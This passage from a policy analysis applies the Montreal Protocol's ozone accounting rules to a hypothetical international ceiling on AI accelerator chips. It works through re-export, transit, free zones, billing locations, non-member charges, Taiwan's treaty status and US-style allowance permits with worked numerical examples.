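If Malaysian officials mistook this shipment for re-export and recorded 100 accelerators in and 100 out, every country's consumption would stay the same, and only the trade totals would be inflated. Recording only one leg is much worse. If Malaysia records only the arrival, its consumption is 100 and total consumption across all countries is 1,100, which is 100 more than were made. If it records only the departure, its consumption is minus 100 and the total is 900. Malaysia could then import and keep another 100 accelerators, and its recorded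 consumption would be zero.

Because the formula adds imports and subtracts exports, a country through which many accelerators pass has an incentive to record exports more thoroughly than imports. An agreement could remove that incentive by letting a country subtract an accelerator only if it had earlier recorded the same one as produced or imported. The ozone accounts apply a narrow version of this rule. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), a country can deduct exports of feedstock only if it also reports producing the same group of chemicals that year. A general rule would have been hard to enforce for CFCs, because one tonne of CFC-12 is indistinguishable from the next. Serial numbers would make it easier to enforce for accelerators, although a chip's export should not have to fall in the same calendar year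 as its production or import.

### Leaving out the servers

Another variant applies the ozone treaty's product exclusion to servers. Mexico still imports 600 chips, but the 590 it sends to the United States in servers no longer count as Mexican exports or US imports. All the other shipments in the original example are bare chips, so the exclusion doesn't affect them.

| Hypothetical consumption | Original example | 100 in transit to India | Servers left out |
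|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 10 | 10 | 600 |
| United States | 890 | 890 | 300 |
| Malaysia | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| China | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| India | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total in the last column is correct, so adding up the national figures would not reveal that the account assigns Mexico 590 accelerators that run in the United States. The error grows if Taiwan installs the other 300 in servers before shipping them, which is realistic because Taiwan sells the United States many complete servers. Taiwan's consumption is then 300, Mexico's is still 600, and the United States' is zero, although 890 of the 1,000 accelerators run there.

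Ceilings based on such figures would constrain the wrong governments. If an agreement halved each country's consumption in the last column, Mexico could import 300 accelerators a year, and its server factories would have to turn away work even though they export nearly everything they make. American data centres' supply would depend on how Mexico allocated its ceiling. The United States could also avoid using its own ceiling of 150 by sending the chips to a foreign server factory first.

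The location of the factories would also matter. Kelly's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, reports that in 2025 Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron announced plans to build AI servers in Texas. These Taiwanese contract manufacturers also have large plants in northern Mexico. If the hypothetical assembly work moved from Mexico to the United States and servers did not count, 590 accelerators would move from Mexico's consumption to US consumption, although the same data centres would be running the same chips. If servers did count, US consumption would be 890 before and after the move.

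### Chips that stay over the new year

Re-export can distort a single year's figures even when records are complete. If a dealer in Malaysia imports the 100 accelerators in December, stores them, and exports them to India in January, Malaysia's consumption rises by 100 in the first year and falls by 100 in the second. World consumption still equals production in both years, because the accelerators count toward Malaysia's consumption until India imports them. But Malaysia could exceed an annual ceiling in the first year even though it keeps none of them.

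Negative consumption is routine under the ozone treaty, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes the negative figures unchanged. For the countries that had reported on 2025 by late August 2026, combined consumption was about minus 276 weighted tonnes of CFCs and minus 8,479 of carbon tetrachloride. The formulas have no term for carrying a negative figure into another year, so a country cannot use one to offset an excess in a later year or the year before.

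The European Environment Agency's *Production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances* (2017) shows the combined consumption of 33 European countries falling from about 420,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 to below zero in 2002. From then until 2015 it was positive only in 2003, 2006 and 2012, and only slightly. The agency attributes this to firms exporting or destroying old stocks, and to the chemicals they destroyed or exported having higher ozone-depleting potentials than those they made or imported. Weighting would have the same effect on chips. A country that imports 100 accelerators with a weight of 0.3 and exports 100 from stock with a weight of 1 has a consumption of minus 70. The negative figure is correct because the country has as many chips as before but less computing capacity.

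The excess before a negative year is harder to deal with. Several ozone parties have exceeded a limit because they made a chemical in one year and planned to get rid of it in a later one. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/17*, from 2006, lists the explanations that parties had offered: production awaiting destruction, use as feedstock, or export for the basic domestic needs of developing countries, and imports awaiting use as feedstock, which were within the rules anyway. By 2010 the secretariat had counted 29 cases of excess since 1999, involving 12 parties. In *Decision XXII/20*, the parties then agreed to take no further action over stockpiled production of these kinds if the country reports that it has measures to prevent any other use. Four parties reported five such cases for 2024.

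These decisions would not help a hub that buys accelerators in December and sells them in January. The excuse for later export covers only goods that a country has produced for the basic domestic needs of developing countries. Imports awaiting re-export are not on the list, and under the 2006 decision, new kinds of case go to the Implementation Committee, which examines possible breaches of the treaty. That may be tolerable for a chemical that few countries still import in large amounts, but a chip hub could have the same problem every year.

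Simply forgiving the excess would create a loophole. For example, a hypothetical hub with a ceiling of 60 accelerators a year imports 60 in the first year for its own use and another 100 that it will ship out the following January.

| Hypothetical hub, ceiling 60 | Imports | Exports | Consumption | Put to use at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 160 | 0 | 160 | 60 |
| Second year, if it buys 60 for itself | 60 | 100 | −40 | 60 |
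| Second year, if it buys 160 for itself | 160 | 100 | 60 | 160 |

If the hub buys 60 for itself again in the second year, its consumption over the two years totals 120, which equals two annual ceilings. But if other governments have forgiven the first year's excess and still let the hub subtract the January exports, it can buy 160 in the second year, keep them all and report a consumption of 60. It then has 220 new accelerators in use, although its ceilings for the two years total 120. Neither ozone decision has a provision against this.

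The simplest fix is to let the hub subtract the 100 accelerators in the year it imported them, once it has proved that they left in January. It could not subtract them again. Its consumption in the first year would be 60, and it could buy only 60 for itself in the second. World consumption would be 100 below production in the first year and 100 above it in the second, as happens with cargo that is at sea when the year ends.

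A ceiling on the average of several years would also work, and it would spare officials the paperwork. But with a three-year average, a country could acquire all three years' accelerators in the first year and start using them at once. This would have mattered less for CFCs, because a user who buys CFCs early mostly stores them, whereas someone who installs an accelerator two years early gets two more years of computing from it. For the same reason, any allowance for stored chips should apply only to chips in sealed crates. Otherwise a dealer could run them all year and then export them as stock.

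### What server trade figures leave out

Real trade in AI servers roughly resembles the example. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (2026) gives figures from the Mexican bank Banamex for the first half of 2026, when Taiwan supplied 36 per cent of US server imports and Mexico 34.5 per cent. Taiwan exported $72.2 billion of AI servers to the United States, and Mexico exported $60.4 billion. In the second quarter, Mexico's share was close to 40 per cent, ahead of Taiwan's. China's share of US purchases of computer equipment had fallen from 60.4 per cent in 2017 to 2 per cent.

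These figures are imprecise. If $72.2 billion is 36 per cent of US server imports, the total is about $201 billion, but if $60.4 billion is 34.5 per cent, the total is only $175 billion. The shares and the dollar amounts probably cover different ranges of products. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) puts Mexico's server exports to all countries at $82.9 billion for the same six months, and the US share of those exports over the previous year at 93.9 per cent. That implies sales to the United States of about $78 billion, almost 30 per cent more than Banamex's figure. Customs categories may explain some of the difference, since Kelly notes that the category for Mexico's computer exports includes laptops, although servers, motherboards and data-centre components make up most of it.

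Better dollar figures would still not be enough to calculate how many accelerators Mexico keeps. A machine's gross export value includes all its parts, most of which were imported. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026) cites an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that Mexican makers of computers and other electronics import more than 95 per cent of their inputs, mainly from Asia. Mexico's imports from Taiwan totalled $43.9 billion in the first half of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. Servers accounted for $28.4 billion of these imports, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, and some were presumably unfinished machines that Mexican plants completed and sent north.

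The value left after subtracting imported content cannot be used as Mexico's share, because it measures what Mexicans earn from making servers rather than where the accelerators go. A deputy economy minister of the state of Chihuahua told the *Financial Times* that Mexico could realistically hope to supply 3 to 7 per cent of each server, for instance by making cooling equipment and some of the electronics. Even if Mexico reached 7 per cent, its consumption of accelerators would still be zero if it exported every server.

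Measuring trade in dollars can even make consumption negative for a country that keeps some of the chips it imports. Suppose each accelerator in the hypothetical example costs $30,000, and a finished server sells for $40,000 per accelerator inside it. Mexico imports 600 accelerators for $18 million and exports 590 in servers for $23.6 million, so its consumption in dollars would be minus $5.6 million. Yet it has kept 10 accelerators worth $300,000, and its gross exports are almost eighty times that amount.

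Gross figures also count the same goods again each time they cross a border. Mexico is a major destination for American exports of AI-related goods as well as a major source of imports. The economist Michael Waugh attributes part of this trade to supply chains that cross the border several times, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), an article on research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If a firm in Texas sends 50 accelerators to a factory in Ciudad Juárez and gets them back in servers, both countries' imports and exports rise by 50. These increases cancel out in the formula if both countries count the accelerators on both trips.

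A hub's imports and exports largely cancel, so its consumption is a small difference between two large numbers, and a small error in either can distort it. Brack and colleagues found that Singapore reported CFC consumption of 6.6 weighted tonnes for 2004, while customs data showed imports of 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports of 2,043 tonnes, not counting trade with Indonesia. A 1 per cent error in the imports would have been 20 tonnes, three times the consumption Singapore reported. In the chip example, if Mexico counted one eight-accelerator server twice among its exports, its calculated consumption would fall from 10 to 2.

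Brack and colleagues suggested publishing more detailed trade data to show which countries handle large amounts that don't appear in their consumption figures. A chip agreement should likewise publish each country's imports and exports next to its consumption. If neither of two countries produces accelerators, one that imports 600 and exports 590 has the same consumption as one that imports 10 and exports none, but the first deserves more attention.

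### Free zones and bonded warehouses

Free trade zones are areas where a country waives some tariffs and simplifies paperwork to attract business. There are an estimated 7,000 or so worldwide, according to a note from CITES (2025), the treaty on trade in endangered species. Some governments treat these zones as foreign soil for customs purposes, which makes it harder to distinguish imports from goods in transit. When Brack and colleagues enquired in 2006, Malaysian officials said that their free zone counted as outside the country, and Singapore did not monitor ozone-depleting chemicals in its zone. Argentina, however, required licences for everything that entered or left a zone.

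The ozone treaty has no exemption for free zones, and an account of chips should not have one either. If the 100 accelerators that Taiwan sends to Malaysia go into a data centre inside a free zone, Taiwan subtracts them as exports, but Malaysia does not add them as imports if it regards the zone as foreign. Recorded world consumption is then 900, and 100 working accelerators are missing from every country's account. Governments can close this gap by agreeing that a country's account covers its whole territory, including free zones, regardless of its tariff law.

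That rule does not make every container in a free zone an import, since the same test for transit can apply inside and outside the zone. Hong Kong's ozone licensing is a practical starting point. Under the Trade and Industry Department's *Ozone Depleting Substances* rules, an importer of transhipment cargo must present a combined import and export licence if the cargo has a through bill of lading, a single transport document for the whole journey. The importer must also notify the department within 14 days after the goods arrive. The licence gives the government a record of the cargo, and nothing in decision IV/14 prevents a transit country from keeping such a record as long as it leaves the cargo out of its reported imports and exports.

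A workable test would treat accelerators as in transit if the transport document names a destination in another country when the chips are shipped, and the crates stay sealed under customs control until they leave the transit country. If anyone opens a crate, installs the chips or sells them to a local user, the shipment becomes an import, and if the chips later leave, the country reports an export. Much of this follows the distinction Brack and colleagues draw, but the seal requirement is an addition and is stricter than ozone practice has been. In the Netherlands, for example, firms could move ozone-depleting chemicals from one container to another, and from Rotterdam to Ostend in Belgium, while the goods were still officially in transit.

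Bonded warehouses also need a time limit. A stay in one can count as transit, and decision IV/14 does not limit how long it may last. A dealer could therefore keep thousands of accelerators in a bonded warehouse for years, ready for local buyers, without adding them to any country's consumption. The obvious fix is to count the chips as imports after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. The exact length matters little if every country uses the same one, although a shorter period would add more December cargo to the hub's consumption and a longer one would leave more chips out of every country's figures.

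Some cargo changes destination on the way. If the 100 accelerators in transit to India are sold to a Japanese buyer while they are in a Malaysian port, the simplest approach is for Malaysia to record an import and an export, and for Japan to record an import. Taiwan's records still show an export to India, but every country's consumption is correct. The destination Taiwan recorded matters for checking the records, and it affects the deduction if the chips go to a country outside the agreement.

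It would also be sensible to refuse the export deduction when an exporter cannot name a destination. Brack and colleagues report that about 50 tonnes of the refrigerant R22 entered Mauritius in 2005 and left again, and that the authorities could not find out which port it went to. The reporting instructions in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Appendix I* have a column for the country of destination, but the treaty's main reporting article does not require countries to fill it in. A chip agreement could make that column compulsory. Otherwise a country could subtract a shipment from its consumption when no other country had reason to add it to theirs.

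### Invoices and deliveries

Company accounts create a different kind of phantom trade, because they can record a sale of accelerators in a country the chips never enter. Big companies commonly have one office handle the invoices for purchases in many countries. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its sales in the quarter from August to October 2024 to Singapore, which drew suspicion when people were asking how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained its chips. Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, Tan See Leng, told parliament that Singapore was only where the customers were billed. The products Nvidia physically delivered there came to less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and most went to large enterprises and the government (Fortune, 2025).

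Singapore's share by billing location was again 22 per cent in the second quarter of Nvidia's 2026 financial year, according to the company's filing, as quoted by the technology news site Wccftech. Nvidia says in the filing that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere".

A treaty office that took its import figures from invoices could count chips twice or assign them to the wrong country. For example, the American buyer of the 300 accelerators that come straight from Taiwan might have the bill sent to a subsidiary in Singapore. If Singapore records 300 imports from the invoice and the United States records 300 from the delivery, total consumption comes to 1,300 instead of 1,000. If both countries use the invoice, the mistake is harder to notice because the total is correct, but Singapore's consumption is recorded as 300 and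 that of the United States as only 590.

Nvidia has since changed how it reports sales by country, but the new figures are no better for this purpose. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its accounts for the year to January 2026, sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. With earlier years recalculated in the same way, countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China now account for a combined 3.3 per cent of revenue for the year to January 2025. On the old basis, Singapore alone had 22 per cent in one quarter of that year, so the new method nearly eliminated its share although the chips' routes had not changed.

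A customer's headquarters can also be a misleading guide to where chips go. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, about a fifth of the total. But Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from these customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. Even that estimate does not show where the chips are, since an American company can have its accelerators delivered to a data centre in Malaysia.

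Trade should be recorded according to where the chips physically go. The exporting country records the place of delivery named on the transport document as the destination, and the country where the chips arrive records the import, regardless of who paid for them or where the buyer has its head office. If the delivery address is a freight company's warehouse in Singapore, the transit test determines whether Singapore has imported them. A sale that moves no goods needs no entry, so a crate of accelerators can change owners three times in a bonded warehouse without affecting any country's consumption.

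## Which territories have an account, and exports to those that do not

A country can safely subtract an export from its consumption because the receiving country adds it to its own. This doesn't work when the receiving country keeps no account. If Taiwan sold 40 accelerators to a country outside a chip agreement and subtracted them, they would leave Taiwan's figures without entering anyone else's. The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* addresses this in a proviso to the consumption formula in Article 3. Since 1 January 1993, parties have been unable to subtract exports to non-parties, so those chemicals count toward the exporter's consumption.

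### The charge and the trade bans

Counting exports to non-parties as the exporter's own consumption keeps them under the exporter's limit. It also gives non-parties a reason to join, because their buyers, unlike buyers in member countries, have to compete with the exporter's own users for a shrinking supply. The US Congress wrote this rule into its definition of consumption, which subtracts only exports to parties (text on OpenJurist).

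Article 4 goes further and bans most of the trade. Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993, on the day the charge began. They also agreed to list products containing these chemicals and ban their import from non-parties. They agreed to study doing the same for products that are made with the chemicals but do not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. They promised to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports of plants that make them.

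The Protocol bans exports to non-parties and also counts them toward the exporting country's consumption, mostly for historical reasons. The 1987 text banned these exports only for developing countries, so the counting rule was the main deterrent for industrial exporters until the London amendments of 1990 extended the ban to all parties. The rule still matters when a shipment breaks the ban, because the exporting country cannot subtract those chemicals from its consumption.

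It is hard to tell how much these rules achieved. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists China and India among the 42 non-party states at the London meeting of June 1990, and both later joined. But the meeting also set up a fund to help developing countries with their costs, so we can't attribute their joining to the trade rules alone.

Treating members and non-members differently raised a legal objection, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which then governed most world trade, required its own members not to discriminate among one another. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) gives the conclusions of a sub-group on trade that considered the objection in February 1987. The sub-group provisionally decided that GATT's Article XX would permit the discrimination if the measures were clearly not arbitrary or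 unjustifiable. Paragraph (b) of the article covers measures to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and the sub-group thought that paragraph (g), on conserving exhaustible natural resources, might also apply.

Several of the experts argued that if the restrictions exempted non-parties that could show they kept to the limits, there would be no discrimination to justify, because a country's treatment would depend on its conduct rather than its membership. The sub-group put this exemption in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled wording, throughout its draft article on trade. The draft covered imports of the chemicals and exports of the technology, but the sub-group left exports of the chemicals for "further deliberation".

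The final treaty kept the exemption, under which parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties has found it in full compliance and it has submitted data to prove this. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, for example, refuses export licences for non-parties except those that meet these conditions.

However, the exemption lifts only the bans in Article 4. Article 3, which stops a party from subtracting exports to non-parties when it calculates its consumption, makes no exception for non-parties that comply. On the plain text, a party may therefore sell to such a country but may not subtract the sale. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's reporting instructions leave a way around this, because their definition of a non-party is subject to any decision of the parties. A chip agreement should put the exemption in both its trade bans and its consumption formula. A country that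 reports like a member and keeps to a ceiling effectively has an account, so also counting its imports against the exporter would count the same accelerators twice.

A state can also be a party for some chemicals and a non-party for others, depending on which amendments it has accepted. A paper from the parties' fifteenth meeting, on UNEP's website, proposed that a state bound by the limits on consuming HCFCs (a class of CFC substitutes) but not by the limits on producing them should count as a non-party when it exported HCFCs and as a party when it imported them. Governments in a chip agreement would face the same complication if they later extended it to slower accelerators and some members did not ratify the change.

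The treaty treats HFCs more leniently. According to UNEP's *Article 7*, its trade bans on HFCs do not start until 2033, and until then the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's online forms do not accept HFC exports or imports reported as trade with non-parties. The secretariat therefore lets exporters subtract all their HFC exports, wherever they go. This spares exporters a penalty while countries are still ratifying the 2016 amendment, but it also means that an HFC shipment to a country without an HFC limit does not count toward any country's limit.

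### A thousand accelerators with China outside

The AI treaty drafts do not subtract exports, so they contain no such charge, and applying it to chips is an extrapolation. Suppose that China is not a member in the earlier example, where Taiwan makes 1,000 accelerators and 40 of them reach China through Malaysia.

| Hypothetical consumption | No charge, Malaysia re-exports the 40 | Charge, Malaysia re-exports the 40 | Charge, the 40 are in transit |
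|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Mexico | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 890 | 890 | 890 |
| Malaysia | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Total for members | 960 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The members' total equals production again when members can't subtract exports to non-parties. If they could, 40 working accelerators would drop out of the account. If the Malaysian dealer re-exports the chips, Malaysia has imported 100 and can't subtract the 40 it sold to China, so its consumption is 100. If the 40 only change ships at a Malaysian port, Malaysia doesn't report them and its consumption is 60. In that case Taiwan has exported 960 accelerators to members and 40 to a non-party, so its consumption is 40.

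The customs label therefore decides which country counts the 40 when the shipment ends up in a non-party, but not when all the countries are members. Malaysia's total is 40 lower if the shipment is labelled transit, and Taiwan's is 40 lower if it is labelled an export to Malaysia. If each country uses the label that lowers its own total, Taiwan subtracts the 40, Malaysia never adds them, and the combined total falls back to 960. If each accepts the other's label, both count the 40 and the combined total is 1,040. A chip agreement that has large non-members would therefore need a strict test for transit and somebody to settle disputes about it.

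On a longer route, the charge falls on the last member to export the chips. This gives that member's government a reason to have its customs officers stop the chips, and they are the last people who can. The charge can still seem unfair. Suppose 40 accelerators bound for India, a member, are at a Malaysian port when their owner sells them to a Chinese buyer. Under the simple rule for cargo that changes destination, Malaysia records an import and an export but can't subtract the export, so its consumption rises by 40 even though the crates went no further into the country than the port.

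A dealer who smuggles the 40 accelerators out of Malaysia does not lower Malaysia's consumption either, because Malaysia has recorded the import but not the export. False paperwork is a bigger problem. If the dealer declares India as the destination but ships to China, Malaysia subtracts 40 accelerators that India never receives. The charge is therefore only as reliable as the records of destinations, which are voluntary under the ozone treaty.

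### Outsiders with their own factories

If all the large producers are members, the charge limits how many accelerators outsiders can get. Suppose the four members' ceilings add up to 1,000. Each accelerator sold to China then leaves one fewer for the members, and governments short of accelerators will probably try to prevent such sales. A member that doesn't need its whole ceiling has less reason to prevent them. With a ceiling of 100 and a need for 60, Malaysia could sell China 40 accelerators every year without breaking any limit. Only a ban would stop that, which is a good argument for having both a ban and the charge, as the ozone treaty does.

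The charge has no effect on accelerators that an outsider makes for itself, and China already makes some. Huawei designs its own accelerators and sells them in systems as large as the CloudMatrix 384. Suppose that, in the example, China makes 300 accelerators a year and receives 40 from members. Cutting off the 40 would lower its supply from 340 to 300, about 12 per cent, whereas a country without factories would lose its whole supply. The members' consumption would still total 1,000, which excludes the 300 that China makes.

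The loss might not last, because Chinese buyers who could no longer get foreign accelerators would order more from domestic firms, which could then afford to expand. Those firms could also supply other countries outside the agreement, giving their governments less reason to join.

The other parts of Article 4 are more relevant to this problem than the charge. Members could refuse to buy accelerators from non-members, and could withhold the machines and materials for making them. An import ban would hurt a producer that depends on foreign customers, but China has a very large home market. Withholding equipment could slow its factories for as long as Chinese suppliers could not replace it. Neither measure would substitute for China's membership, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement makes China a founding member.

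### Taiwan's place in the ozone rules

Taiwan is the main maker of advanced accelerators, but it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It could not simply ratify the ozone treaty, which is open to states and regional economic organisations. British government letters from 1993 show that the parties mostly left the matter undecided.

DTI's *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a letter from Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, gives two readings of Article 4, which bans trade with "any State not party". On the first, if Taiwan is not a state, it can't be a "State not party", and trade with it may continue. On the second, anywhere that isn't a party is a non-party, and the bans apply. The United States and Japan took the first view, according to *Points to make*, a British speaking note from the Environment, Science and Energy Department. The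 European Commission took the second because the Community's regulation said "non-Parties", according to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

At the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, British officials looked for a way to apply the treaty to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. They discussed a formal decision of the parties and an informal understanding about Article 4. Then Taiwan made a public statement at the meeting, and the British believed this ended any chance of Chinese agreement. Hogwood (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*, noted that the parties could decide by a two-thirds vote without China, but thought they were unlikely to do so. Britain's environment department called China's participation "the jewel in the crown", and nobody wanted to risk its withdrawal.

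Britain therefore favoured the American reading, which protected Hong Kong's CFC trade with Taiwan and British-owned plants there. In *Montreal Protocol* (1993), Barrett, a legal adviser at the Foreign Office, considered this reading legitimate but "rather literal", and not fully in line with the treaty's environmental aims. The other reading might have produced an "unliftable ban", because Taiwan could not join and the exemption for complying outsiders needed a finding by the parties, which China would presumably have opposed. But Hogwood acknowledged that if Article 4 did not apply to Taiwan, as the American reading held, the parties could no longer use the article's trade bans to make Taiwan comply.

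The trade department thought governments could still restrict trade on their own initiative if Taiwan ignored the limits. Fletcher argued that GATT's health exception would cover this. GATT forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries "where the same conditions prevail", and he considered a government's CFC policy one of those conditions. He thought the same logic would require parties that restricted trade with other non-complying GATT members to treat a non-complying Taiwan the same way.

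Some of the rules adopted the literal reading. In June 1993, Barrett reviewed a draft Community regulation that now used the phrase "any State not party" in four of its five trade articles. The 2013 edition of the US rules, *40 CFR 82*, defines a non-party as a foreign state that has not ratified, and a footnote adds that "Taiwan is not considered a foreign state". By contrast, the heading of the trade article in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/590* (2024) also mentions "territories not covered by the Protocol", which describes Taiwan without calling it a state.

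Read literally, the Protocol could allow a party to sell CFCs to Taiwan but not to subtract the sale from its consumption. Article 3 bars parties from subtracting exports to "non-Parties", a term that British officials wanted to remove from Community law because it seemed to include Taiwan. The US statute supports the same reading because it subtracts only exports to parties, and Taiwan is not one. However, it also requires courts to read the definition consistently with the treaty.

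Taiwan is not a party to the Protocol but has adopted many of its rules. WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020) records an import ban under Taiwan's regulation on chemicals controlled by the Protocol, which Taiwan justifies with the same health exception. In February 2025 its environment ministry issued two sets of rules on HFCs in response to the 2016 amendment, according to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025). But the treaty requires only parties to report data, so Taiwan does not have to submit its own account to the secretariat.

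### What a chip agreement would have to settle about Taiwan

The Montreal Protocol's parties could leave Taiwan's status vague because Taiwan was not their main supplier of ozone-depleting substances. In the chip example, Taiwan makes all 1,000 accelerators. If a chip agreement treated Taiwan as a non-party and copied the Protocol's ban on imports from non-parties, its members would lose their whole supply.

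They could leave Taiwan outside and allow the trade. Members would still add whatever they imported to their own accounts, so with China a member again, the members' consumption would still add up to the full 1,000. But no limit would apply to Taiwan's production, to the accelerators it installed at home or to those it sold directly to other outsiders. Counting exports to non-members as consumption would also distort trade that goes to Taiwan and back. If an American firm sent 50 accelerators to a Taiwanese server factory and got them back in servers, the United States could not subtract the 50 when they left but would have to add them when they returned, so its consumption would rise by 50 even though it had no more accelerators than before.

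Taiwan could also be counted within China's account. In the example, China would then have a production of 1,000 and a consumption of 40. The arithmetic works, but the government in Beijing would hold the production limit for factories it does not control and would have to answer for their records. The ozone treaty lets territories within one party have different terms. UNEP records that when China extended the treaty to Macao, it declared that the special terms for developing countries would not apply there. This is not a model for Taiwan, because China made the declaration.

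Giving Taiwan its own account as a customs territory is probably the most workable answer. The World Trade Organization, GATT's successor, already has it as a member under the name Chinese Taipei, alongside China. A chip agreement could open membership to states and separate customs territories and state that membership implies nothing about statehood. It would also have to say whether Taiwan votes and who inspects its packaging plants, and for the purposes of the account it would have to count goods moving between Taiwan and mainland China as exports and imports. Governments should settle all this before they sign. The ozone parties tried to do it afterwards, when China was already a member and they were afraid of losing it.

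### One account for several countries

The European Union has the opposite arrangement, with many parties sharing one consumption limit. Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets members of a regional economic integration organisation meet their consumption limits jointly if their combined consumption stays within their combined limits. The organisation and all its member states must be parties, and they must tell the secretariat the terms of their agreement before the reduction takes effect. The EU is the only organisation that qualifies. Its members still have separate production limits, though they may agree to share those for HFCs.

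Suppose Germany and Finland each have a consumption ceiling of 50 accelerators. Germany imports 100 from Taiwan, builds them into servers and sends 70 to Finland. If the countries are counted separately, Germany's consumption is 30 and Finland's is 70, so Finland is 20 over its ceiling. If they are counted jointly, Germany's export of 70 cancels out Finland's import of 70, and their consumption is 100, which equals their combined ceiling.

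EU officials do not need to record that trade for the treaty. According to Respectus' *Ozone Layer* (2024), the EU regulation defines an import as entry into the Union's customs territory, so goods driven from Germany to Finland are not imports. The same definition for chips would avoid a lot of paperwork. If a dealer in Finland later sold 10 of the accelerators to a non-member, they would count against the EU as a whole, and nobody would have to work out which member state had first imported them. But the account would not show how many accelerators each member state has.

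A joint account would also solve the problem of servers assembled in Mexico. In the example, the United States and Mexico together import 900 accelerators from Taiwan, and their joint consumption is 900 whether or not officials count the 590 that cross the border in servers. The ozone treaty would not allow this, because the two countries do not belong to a qualifying organisation, but a chip agreement could let any group of members combine their accounts. The group would have to accept joint responsibility for the total, and each member would have to trust the others' customs services at the outer border. Members outside the group might object, since a country below its ceiling could combine accounts with one that wants more chips, so more of the permitted accelerators would end up in use.

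## Dividing a national ceiling among firms

A treaty ceiling binds a government, but companies make and ship the goods. The government has to set how much each company may produce or import, and the companies' shares have to add up to the national figure, even though nobody knows at the start of the year how much they will export. The United States does this with permits called allowances, which it introduced for CFCs and halons. It has used a similar system for HFCs since 2022.

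### What US companies spend and recover

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) developed the programme in 1988. The proposed rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1994) describes how EPA gathered figures on production and trade, used them to set the national ceilings, and gave each company allowances based on what it had made or imported in earlier years. The final rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995), lists these baselines to the kilogram. For the solvent methyl chloroform, Dow Chemical had 125,200,200 kilograms of consumption allowances and DuPont had 2 kilograms. Each year a company received a percentage of its baseline. For CFCs, this was 25 per cent in 1994 and 1995 and zero from 1996.

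The two kinds of allowance match the treaty's two limits. A company that makes a tonne uses a production allowance and a consumption allowance, and a company that imports a tonne uses only a consumption allowance. Exporting uses no allowances, and the exporter can ask EPA for new consumption allowances equal to what it shipped. It does not normally get production allowances back, because exporting does not lower production.

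The current HFC rules, in *Production and Consumption Controls* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), weight each gas by its effect on the climate. A producer must use equal numbers of production and consumption allowances at the same time. An importer must use its allowances when the ship berths, when the truck or train crosses the border, or when the aircraft reaches its first US stop.

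To recover allowances, an exporter must send EPA the bill of lading, the invoice and the export declaration. It must also give the recipient, the port, the date, the destination country, and whether it bought the gas before or after 1 January 2022, when the limits began. EPA replies within 15 working days and gives the allowances to the company the exporter names, which can be the producer, the importer or the exporter itself. The rules for HCFCs, in the eCFR's *Availability of consumption allowances in addition to baseline consumption allowances*, also require a written statement from the producer or importer that it used allowances for the goods. Without that condition, a company could earn allowances by exporting goods for which no one had used any.

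Goods in transit need no allowances if they leave the country within six months, stay out of US commerce, and are not repackaged, sorted or altered on the way. The HFC rules count goods as imports when they reach any place under US jurisdiction, including a free zone, regardless of how customs law treats them. EPA's 1994 proposal had treated free zones as outside US jurisdiction.

A hypothetical company that makes, imports and exports HFCs starts the year with 100 production allowances and 120 consumption allowances, each covering one weighted tonne.

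| Event | Production allowances left | Consumption allowances left |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 100 | 120 |
| Makes 80 tonnes | 20 | 40 |
| Imports 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Exports 50 and applies to EPA | 20 | 10 |
| EPA approves the application | 20 | 60 |
| Moves 25 through a US port in transit | 20 | 60 |
| Makes 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Imports 40 | 0 | 0 |

Over the year the company makes 100 tonnes, imports 70 and exports 50. Its consumption under the treaty's formula is 120 tonnes, which equals the number of consumption allowances it started with.

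The same arithmetic keeps the whole country under its ceiling. If companies start with *A* consumption allowances and recover *R*, they can make and import at most *A* + *R* tonnes. As long as *R* is no larger than real exports, production plus imports minus exports cannot exceed *A*. A false export claim can put the country over its ceiling, because the company gets allowances for goods still in the country.

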